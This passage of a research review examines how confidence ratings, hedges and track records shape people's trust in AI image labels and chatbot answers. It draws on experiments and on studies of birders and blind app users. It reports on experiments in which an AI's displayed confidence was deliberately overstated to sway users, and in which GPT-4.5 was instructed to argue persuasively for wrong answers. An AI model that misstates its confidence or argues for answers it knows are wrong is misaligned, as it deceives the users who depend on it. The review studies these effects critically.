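The constant γ sets the strength of the distortion. The researchers used 0.71, which makes a stated 90% feel like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. The correction roughly inverts the formula, so the screen shows a true chance of 80% as more than 90%.

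When the researchers applied this correction to the calibrated model, people's decisions in both experiments followed the predictions more closely than with calibration alone, but trust ratings still didn't change. The correction pushes most numbers towards 0 or 100%, which may simply have made the differences between cases easier to notice. A closer match to the predictions also doesn't prove that people decided better.

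These experiments separate calibration from accuracy, but they provide little evidence about image labelling. Participants saw no pictures or labels, and the models were much better calibrated to begin with than leading assistants were on *WorldVQA*. Participants also couldn't have learned much about a 9-point error from 20 outcomes. If a model is right 70% of the time, its score on 20 cases will often vary by chance between 10 and 18. It takes about 80 cases to distinguish a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy from chance.

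### When overstated confidence could help

The prospect-theory correction deliberately shows people a number other than the model's best estimate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) go further in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, arguing that an AI should sometimes overstate its confidence because people give its advice too little weight.

They tested this with four tasks, each with two possible answers. People dated paintings, identified cities in photos, spotted sarcasm in online comments and guessed incomes from census data. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, and it was fairly well calibrated, with an error of 0.074. The researchers chose how to overstate it in three steps:

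1. They recorded how people responded to the original advice. People changed their answer or their confidence only about half the time.
2. They trained small neural networks to predict whether a person would respond and by how much.
3. They searched for the change in displayed confidence that would make the predicted final answers most accurate. The change could stretch the scores and set a minimum, but it never altered which answer the AI recommended.

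As a result, the AI never sounded very unsure. The overstated confidence scores raised British participants' final accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities. The improvement was also statistically significant when the researchers combined these results with those from Americans.

This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that overstated confidence did harm on a very similar task. A simple formula explains much of the difference. Suppose a user who is right with probability u sometimes disagrees with an AI that is right with probability a. If the user follows the AI in a share f of the disagreements, chosen at random, then

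joint accuracy = u + f × (a − u).

Getting people to follow the AI more often therefore improves their accuracy more when the AI is much better than they are. On the paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and unaided people 64%, a gap of 26 points. Raising f, the rate at which people follow the AI, from 50% to 80% would add about 8 points to their accuracy. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the gap was 5 points, so the same increase would add 1.5. Overstated confidence there raised adoption by 13 points, which should have improved accuracy by less than a point. Instead, accuracy fell by nearly 5 points because people followed the AI on the wrong photos.

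Overstating confidence can thus raise joint accuracy when the AI is far better than its users and they still resist its advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues may have made participants more likely to resist by telling them the advice was about 80% accurate, which was too low for paintings and cities. Correcting that figure might have helped without distorting any confidence scores.

Their experiment also couldn't measure some harms. Participants had no way to check an answer, so nobody skipped a check because the AI sounded sure, as a user of the overconfident Model B would. Participants also never learned which answers were wrong, so the AI couldn't lose credibility over time. The researchers acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use.

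### After a run of confident errors

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured that loss of credibility with a betting game. Players saw 60 questions with a simulated AI's answers and confidence scores. The questions were invented, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Players judged whether each AI answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether the answer was right.

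In the normal version, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% on right answers and between 20% and 55% on wrong ones. The researchers call these answers calibrated, but they weren't in the strict sense, because every answer with a confidence above 55% was right. The AI's confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of about 0.96. A player who believed every answer with a confidence of at least 45% and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of all answers correctly, and people who saw only normal answers did about that well.

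Other players saw 10 normal answers, then five wrong ones given with 70–100% confidence, then 45 more normal ones. These players went on to bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for players who saw only normal answers. They also misjudged more answers and earned less over the rest of the game, averaging 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2.

A third group saw five right answers given with only 10–40% confidence. Their trust, as measured by their bets, fell less than that of the group that saw confident errors, but they earned hardly more, at 4.2 cents per question. This result is a reason not to hedge image labels that are almost certainly right.

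The researchers also varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors in a row | Earnings per question afterwards | Average bet, last 20 questions | Correct judgments, last 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

A single error had no significant effect on bets. After five errors, people eventually judged the AI's answers almost as well as players who had seen no such errors, but they still bet 1.5 cents less in the last 20 questions. This caution cost them money because a correct bet won as much as a wrong one lost, so anyone more likely to be right than wrong should have bet the full 10 cents.

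Trust had not fully recovered by the end of the game, after 45 normal answers. But the game took less than seven minutes on average, so it can't show whether people would still be wary the next day. Most groups had only about 30 people, which may be why some of the figures don't follow a steady trend.

Distrust also spread from one topic to another. In a version of the experiment that mixed trivia with maths, the AI made confident errors in only one of them. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that topic and by 0.53 cents on the other. Users who see an assistant confidently mislabel several birds might therefore trust its plant labels less too.

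Calibration error is a poor guide to this kind of damage. Dhuliawala and colleagues report that the error was almost the same in every version of the game, because a few bad answers barely change an average over 60. Players reacted to high confidence on answers that proved wrong.

### One serious mistake

Not every error has the same effect. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025), Freel, Pias and colleagues asked 364 people to review 14 images with an AI classifier. Some acted as military operators looking for security risks, and others as social media moderators protecting children. For most participants, the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless image at the start, at the end or at a random point, and for the rest it made no mistakes. Other people had rated beforehand how severe each false alarm would be.

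Trust ratings averaged 3.03 out of 5 in the groups assigned severe errors and 3.27 in those assigned mild ones. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last. It was 3.35 when a mild error came last, so a late error did not by itself lower trust. "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one," one participant wrote. Another, who had seen the classifier get the first picture wrong and the rest right, ended up thinking it was surprisingly good.

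People gave their ratings just after the last image, so a late error was fresh in their minds and no later answers could make up for it. A rating taken a few images later might have been higher. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no errors, the effects of severity and timing were each still barely significant, but the effect of their combination no longer was.

Freel and colleagues conclude that people were less forgiving in the military setting. Compared with no error, a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points there and by 0.55 points in the social media setting. The smaller drop was not significant. But the setting had no significant effect in the overall analysis, and each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, so the two settings may not differ.

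The study didn't vary how confident the classifier sounded, so it can't show whether a hedge would have reduced the loss of trust. It does suggest that a hedge might be most valuable on labels that would do serious harm if wrong, as the cost-loss rule also implies.

### Learning the truth about one answer

*When Should I Trust This?* tested whether warning people that a chatbot's text answer may be wrong reduces the damage to their opinion of the chatbot when it is wrong. Each of 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of one answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and most versions included some sign of its reliability: a label of high or low confidence, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or sources with wording such as "Plant experts agree". People rated the chatbot,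 learned whether the answer was right, and rated it again.

Before they learned the correct answers, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. The ratings differed by only 0.15 points, although the confidence percentages were 55 points apart. The type of indicator also had small effects on trust, which was highest with the high or low label and lowest with the percentage.

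These differences between indicators disappeared once people knew whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. It makes sense that the differences disappeared, because people who know that the only answer they have seen is wrong have little reason to care how it was labelled. Indicators could still be useful, since they are meant to help people before they know the truth.

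Trust still fell slightly further when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. Some of this difference is probably because people who saw high confidence trusted the answer more to begin with, so their trust had further to fall. The effect was also very small and came from one answer per person, whereas the betting game had a whole run of confident errors.

In interviews, eight AI users gave several meanings for "confidence". Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. A one-word image label avoids some of this confusion, because "otter" can't be partly accurate. But a user could still take "otter (85%)" to mean the assistant had verified it.

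### Learning from a track record

Feedback over many answers can teach people how far to trust an AI, but people don't always adjust. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people did 10 tasks each on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After every task, people learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases the estimate didn't change.

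The researchers compared these estimates with a standard formula for learning from evidence:

new estimate = (S × old estimate + right answers) / (S + all answers seen)

S is the number of past answers the old estimate counts for. If someone starts at 80% with an S of 10, one right answer should raise the estimate to 82% and one wrong answer should lower it to 73%. People who prefer round numbers might well ignore a change of 2 points, so an unchanged estimate doesn't prove that they learned nothing. On average, estimates moved about half as far as the formula suggests, but when they moved at all, they moved about as far as it suggests.

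People learn much less when nobody tells them the correct answers. In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, students discussed five two-choice reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

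In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student was unsure about, and the assistant could be right or wrong. In the third, the student had answered the fifth question correctly with great confidence, so the assistant was always wrong. Some students in the third experiment saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The table shows how many students ended up with the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

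| | Assistant had been right on all four | Right on two | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, conversation, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, conversation, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 3, hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| Experiment 3, hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |

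Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. With feedback, students relied on the bad assistant much less, but 61% still accepted its answer when they were unsure of their own. Trust tended to start high and fall as students saw evidence of errors.

Even without feedback, students had some ability to tell when the assistant was right. On the first question, before the assistant had any track record, 84% of those who disagreed with it adopted its answer when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. They had strong views on those questions, which probably helped them notice bad arguments. Sighted users who know animals well may have a similar advantage with photos.

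An image label with no explanation is more like the one-line hint than the conversation. GPT-4.5's hints were much less persuasive than its conversations, perhaps because they included no arguments for wrong answers. An assistant that describes an otter's features in detail may therefore be more persuasive than one that gives only the name.

Feedback also made people more likely to accept a good assistant's mistakes. In the third experiment's conversations, 67% of students accepted a wrong answer from an assistant they knew had been right four times, compared with 38% of those whose assistant had the same record but who received no feedback on it. Someone whose assistant has correctly named a dog, a horse, a swan and a fox may be just as ready to believe it when it mislabels an otter. The assistant in Jones and colleagues' experiments argued for its answers as persuasively as it could, whether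 they were right or wrong. An assistant that hedged on the otter would at least warn the user that its record on easy animals is a poor guide to this one.

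## What people do with image-describing tools in daily life

In daily life, people take their own photos, decide how much the answer matters and check it however they can, such as by looking in a bird guide, asking a colleague or touching the object. In an experiment, researchers choose the pictures and usually decide how participants can check the answers. Interviews and diaries can record people's everyday choices, but they can't measure the effect of a hedge, because nobody gets the same answer both with and without one.

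### What the tools say when unsure

Merlin is a free phone app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds from photos or sound recordings. According to *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), it lists the bird or birds that best match. A list of several birds conveys some doubt without hedging words, much like the lists of candidate labels in the experiments.

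Some apps for blind people hedge in words. One person interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* photographed a package of food and heard that it was "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar". But as of 2024, commercial apps of this kind did not give confidence ratings.

Newer tools rely on general assistants. Be My AI, a feature of the app Be My Eyes, launched with OpenAI's GPT-4, so the rules that developers write for their assistants can affect what blind users hear. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of an assistant's errors (OpenAI, 2025). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Express uncertainty" as only a guideline in an earlier 2025 revision, and "Do not lie" as a user-level rule, which is stronger.

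According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on August 18, 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This could matter when people ask about photos. For example, if someone asks what kind of otter is in a picture of a mink, the assistant could correct the mistake.

These rules describe what OpenAI wants, and its models may behave differently. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, OpenAI's models expressed vague doubt on less than 1% of turns. Ordinary chats contain far more hedges by some measures. Biswas and Lin searched for uncertain wording anywhere in an answer and found it in 62% of answers from Grok, xAI's assistant. A search like that can count a long answer because of a single hedge unrelated to its main claim.

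### How birdwatchers judge an identification

Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 active Merlin users in July and August 2022, choosing people with varying knowledge of birds and AI. Most said the app was right nine or ten times out of ten. They trusted it, partly because they respected the Cornell Lab, but many didn't accept every identification.

Several people first considered whether the app's answer was plausible. They were more willing to believe it when it named a bird that was common in the area, and more sceptical about birds that are hard to tell apart, such as the many small brown species that even ornithologists struggle to identify.

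An invented example shows why rarity matters. Suppose 990 of every 1,000 birds in an area belong to a common species and 10 to a rare lookalike, and an app that ignores location mistakes each species for the other 10% of the time.

| App's answer | Times right | Times wrong | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common species | 891 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Rare species | 9 | 99 | 8.3% |

The app is 90% accurate overall, but it is nearly always wrong when it names the rare bird. A user who knows the local birds can therefore doubt that answer even when the app expresses no uncertainty. Users can give Merlin their location and the season, so its answers may already account for rarity. If so, a user who strongly doubts every rare identification could reject too many correct answers.

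People also compared their photos with the reference photos in the app, checking features such as bill shape. Others played reference recordings until they found one that matched. When the app had identified a bird by its song, some tried to see the bird as well, which is a stronger test than replaying the same recording because it uses new evidence. Some asked more experienced birders, including strangers they found online.

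Four participants considered such checks essential. One never added a bird identified by Sound ID, the app's sound feature, to their personal records without confirming it some other way. So a person can think highly of a tool and still refuse to act on its unconfirmed answers.

Three people with little knowledge of birds said they couldn't judge how accurate the app was. "As far as I know, it's been perfect," one said, but added that they didn't know enough to notice mistakes. If an app is right 90 times out of 100, an expert who catches every error will see a 90% success rate, someone who catches half the errors will see 95%, and someone who catches none will see 100%. The people least able to spot mistakes therefore overestimate the app's accuracy the most. They would benefit most if the app hedged when it was likely to be wrong, though they may also have the fewest ways to check a doubtful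 answer.

No participant described a real situation in which they had decided against using Merlin. Kim and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical case in which a vet needed to know a sick bird's species to choose a treatment. Some participants said they would try the app, and one of them wanted to "triple check" its answer. Others expected it to fail, because sick birds are often young and hard to identify, or because the app had probably not been trained on sick birds. These users could anticipate an out-of-distribution image without a warning from the app.

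The interviews included only active users, so they can't show how many people gave up on Merlin after a few bad identifications. They also depend on what people remembered and chose to share.

### Checking without sight

*Misfitting With AI* draws on interviews with 26 blind or low-vision people in September and October 2023. All of them used Microsoft's Seeing AI, and seven used Be My AI. Before the interviews, the researchers asked each person for three examples of answers they had found reliable, uncertain or doubtful, so the interviews could cover specific incidents as well as general opinions.

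Many checks relied on touch, hearing or memory. One participant felt the packaging of the "ice pop" and recognised it as a three-pack of corn on the cob. Another shook cans to tell beans from corn. A third rejected an app's claim that a shirt was light blue, because the material felt like that of a lavender shirt.

The corn is the clearest case in these interviews of someone noticing that a hedged label was wrong, but it doesn't show that the hedge helped. The participant recognised the package by touch and might have rejected an unhedged "ice pop" label just as quickly. Both of the app's suggestions were frozen snacks, so someone who considered only similar products would not have thought of corn.

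People learned what the apps could do by testing them on things they already knew. One participant used Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it listed brands the bar didn't sell. They also learned to correct common reading errors without checking. One recognised "Heetos" as Cheetos, and another knew that a web address ending in "dot corn" should end in "dot com".

Some participants arranged to ask a sighted friend or relative about important information, but asked whoever was nearby about minor matters. One teacher was surprised when Be My AI described a vending machine in the staff room, and might have dismissed the description if a colleague had not confirmed that the machine was there.

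Comparing apps was less conclusive. One person photographed a room with two apps and heard "clock" from one and "hat" from the other. The disagreement was a useful warning, but it didn't show which answer was right, or whether either was. A participant who had asked Be My AI to read the extension number on their work phone found a better check. They called the number and reached the school counsellor.

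Some people avoided using the apps for tasks where errors were likely and hard to detect, such as looking for stains on clothes. Most experiments can't measure this choice because participants have to answer every question. Under the cost-loss rule, not using the app may be the best decision when a wrong answer would have serious consequences and the user can't check it.

In these interviews, people caught many of the errors because they had other information about the object or place. In the earlier 2017 sessions, blind Twitter users explained away wrong captions, but those captions described strangers' pictures, which participants couldn't touch or compare with a room they knew. The interviews also can't show how many errors participants never discovered.

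### Who wants a confidence rating

The same participants disagreed about whether apps should state their confidence. One, whose cat an app had described as a rattlesnake, would have liked to hear "10% rattlesnake", because the low figure would have suggested that something about the fur resembled a snake. Another wanted a percentage for scanned documents so that they could quickly give up on a bad scan and find someone to read the document. A third participant preferred words such as "possible" or "less certain" and wanted the app to indicate which part of the document was in doubt.

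Others saw little use for ratings. One said that an app either worked or didn't, and that they had "too much stuff going on" to want more information. Another argued that an app couldn't calculate its accuracy without the original document to compare its reading against.

That objection is partly right. A developer can calibrate an app's scores on documents whose text is known, but the scores may be wrong for blurred or badly framed photos. *Misfitting With AI* points out that computer vision is much less accurate on blind people's pictures than its usual test results suggest.

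Most of these opinions were about a feature that participants had not used in a commercial app, and people may change their minds after using it regularly. But blind people who tried the merged descriptions in Chen and colleagues' experiment also disagreed about whether to show support in words or numbers, so a single format is unlikely to suit everyone.

Participants often wanted feedback on the photo as well as an answer. One wondered whether some errors were due more to "my picture taking skills" than to the app. Such a user would know what to do next after a warning that the left side of a package is missing from the picture, but not after a hedge like "possibly" or "60%". Be My AI sometimes gave feedback about a poor photo, but participants wanted it while they were taking the picture.

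### Stakes, repeated questions and second apps

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports records of use as well as opinions. Eleven blind people tried Be My AI in five laboratory tasks each, then used it in their daily lives for 10 days and shared their conversations with the researchers. The study collected 418 interactions, 363 of them from daily life. The researchers later asked participants about the context of each interaction and whether it had met its goal.

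People checked descriptions more carefully when a mistake could do harm. They generally trusted the app to identify food, clothing or cars, but some asked a sighted person to identify medication. For medicine labels or medical reports, participants wanted a sighted person to confirm what the tool read, or wanted answers from several AI tools. Few trusted the app for navigation. One woman described finding a door as "a tag team effort" in which she tested the app's directions with her cane.

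One participant checked colours by asking more than once, especially for black, grey and navy, and became more confident if the answer stayed the same. Researchers also use repeated answers to estimate a model's internal confidence, but a few repetitions are weak evidence. If a model calls a navy shirt "black" 80% of the time, three separate attempts will all produce "black" about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), giving the user a consistent wrong answer. Repeating the question in the same conversation may be even less informative, because the model's input includes its earlier answer.

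Participants also compared answers from different apps when accuracy mattered. This can reveal mistakes that only one app makes, but not errors that the underlying models share. The merged descriptions in Chen and colleagues' experiment had the same limitation.

Challenging an answer doesn't independently check it either. When Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, one man asked, "Does the price actually say $69.99?" The app then gave the correct price, but his question had supplied it, so Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had examined the picture again or just repeated his figure. In the 2023 interviews, another user asked Be My AI whether a "hiking pole" was really a white cane, and the app kept calling it a hiking pole. Users therefore can't assume that an assistant will change its answer only when it is wrong.

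People often noticed errors that conflicted with what they knew. One woman rejected an expiry date of February 2024 on a bag of salad because she knew the salad couldn't be that old. A few participants accepted wrong answers, typically about complicated layouts such as microwave controls and washing machine knobs, where answers were hard to check. A hedge would have helped there only if the user had another way to identify the right button.

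Participants reported success in 83% of the 302 diary interactions in which they sent between 1 and 60 words of follow-up. Some of these successes may have included wrong answers, because participants who didn't notice an error could still report success. Participants also chose which conversations to submit, and most took place in familiar surroundings when they weren't in a hurry. The researchers had taught them ways to steer the app and encouraged them to use these during the diary period, so some of the follow-up questions may reflect that training more than their usual habits.

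In the median diary interaction, the user's messages totalled 10 words and the app's 160. Several participants complained about having to listen to irrelevant details before they could ask their question. Hedges make long descriptions longer, and a general warning in every description would add more to listen to than a short hedge attached to a doubtful colour or number.

When the needed information was missing from a photo or unreadable, taking more pictures solved the problem in 66% of cases. But the app's advice was often generic, such as "hold the camera steady", when the problem was that the object was out of focus or partly outside the frame.

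### How often users question an answer

Conversation logs cover far more people than interviews and don't depend on memory. Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from about 98,000 English conversations that people had shared or agreed to release. In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of those, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

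The researchers then compared replies to answers with and without various features, adjusting for topic, answer length, model and stage of the conversation. The figures below are ratios. A value of 1.10 for checking means that the probability of checking, divided by the probability of accepting, was 10% higher when the answer had that feature.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
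| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Expression of confidence | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

The association between hedges and users' responses is tiny in practical terms. If users check 12 of 100 unhedged answers, challenge 17 and accept 71, then by the ratios in the table they would check about 13 of 100 hedged answers, challenge about 17 and accept about 70. Refusals and disclaimers had stronger associations, perhaps because users who didn't get what they wanted kept asking.

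These figures don't show that hedges cause people to check. Assistants may hedge more on difficult questions, where users would check the answer anyway. They may also hedge answers that are worse in other ways. The figures could instead understate the effect of hedges, because the logs don't record when a hedge sends users to a search engine.

In conversations about technical problems, hedges were associated with slightly more checking and less challenging (ratios of 1.08 and 0.86). Users told that an answer is uncertain may be more inclined to ask "Are you sure?" than to say it is wrong. Biswas and Lin couldn't estimate this contrast for multimedia requests, the category closest to image labelling.

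A conversation's topic, purpose and stage predicted users' replies better than the features of the answer did (average AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.55), although neither was a good predictor. Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers.

Another obstacle to checking was a lack of sources. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. Some apps may have displayed links that the logs didn't preserve. An automated model also classified the users' replies. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of its "check" labels and 92% of its "challenge" labels, but nobody measured how many checks or challenges the model missed.

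### Checking as a routine

If hedges have little to do with whether people check answers, checking may be a habit. Pyae (2026) argues this in *Verification Without Distrust*, based on a survey of 153 people, nearly all of them frequent chatbot users. About 67% agreed that they double-check information from a chatbot before acting on it, while 37% agreed that they generally trust its answers.

People who trusted chatbots more did not report checking their answers less. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), where 0 means no linear relationship. In written comments, some people described both trusting and checking answers. One person usually trusted answers after giving the chatbot all the necessary data, but always checked them anyway.

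The evidence against a link is weaker than that correlation suggests. When Pyae removed five people who had given every item the same rating, the correlation changed to −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. That range includes no relationship, but also a modest tendency for people who trust chatbots more to check less.

The survey also compared different people rather than one person's reactions to different answers. Someone with high general trust might check every number, while someone with low trust might use chatbots only for jokes and check nothing. Either could still check more when a particular answer seemed doubtful, so the survey doesn't rule out that a hedge on a specific label would prompt a check.

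When asked what they always verify, 68% of participants chose facts, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. Many traced their doubts to particular failures, such as wrong calculations and invented references. They seem to make a habit of checking selectively, much as the Merlin users were cautious about small brown birds.

Most participants were students, and about three quarters came from computing or engineering. They may check more than other users, or be more inclined to say they do. Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each and didn't observe any behaviour.

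### Where trust and behaviour part

In the interviews, as in several of the experiments, including Li and colleagues' test with city photos, general trust poorly predicted what people did with an AI's answers. Merlin users, for example, trusted the app but rejected identifications they couldn't confirm.

People's reports of checking are also an imperfect guide to how often they check. Participants in the experiment with hedged medical answers seem to have overstated their use of linked sources, and Pyae's 67% may be similarly inflated. The 28.7% in the logs can't show whether it is, because it is a share of replies rather than people.

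The studies agree more closely about people who have no good way to check an assistant's answers. Students who got no feedback were about as easily persuaded by a bad assistant as by a good one, and some Be My AI users accepted wrong descriptions of appliance controls. In daily life, people can discover some wrong labels more easily than others. Someone told that a package of corn contains "ice pops" will notice the mistake on opening it, but a novice who hears the wrong name for a distant bird may never find out.

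People's existing habits also limit what a hedge can change. Someone who always has a sighted person read medicine labels will do so whether or not the app hedges, and someone who doesn't mind picking up the wrong snack may ignore the hedge. Hedges can help more with answers that people check only sometimes, such as the colour of a dark shirt. The woman who repeated her questions about black, grey and navy already knew that these colours were a problem, but she had to ask again each time to see whether the app's answer would change.
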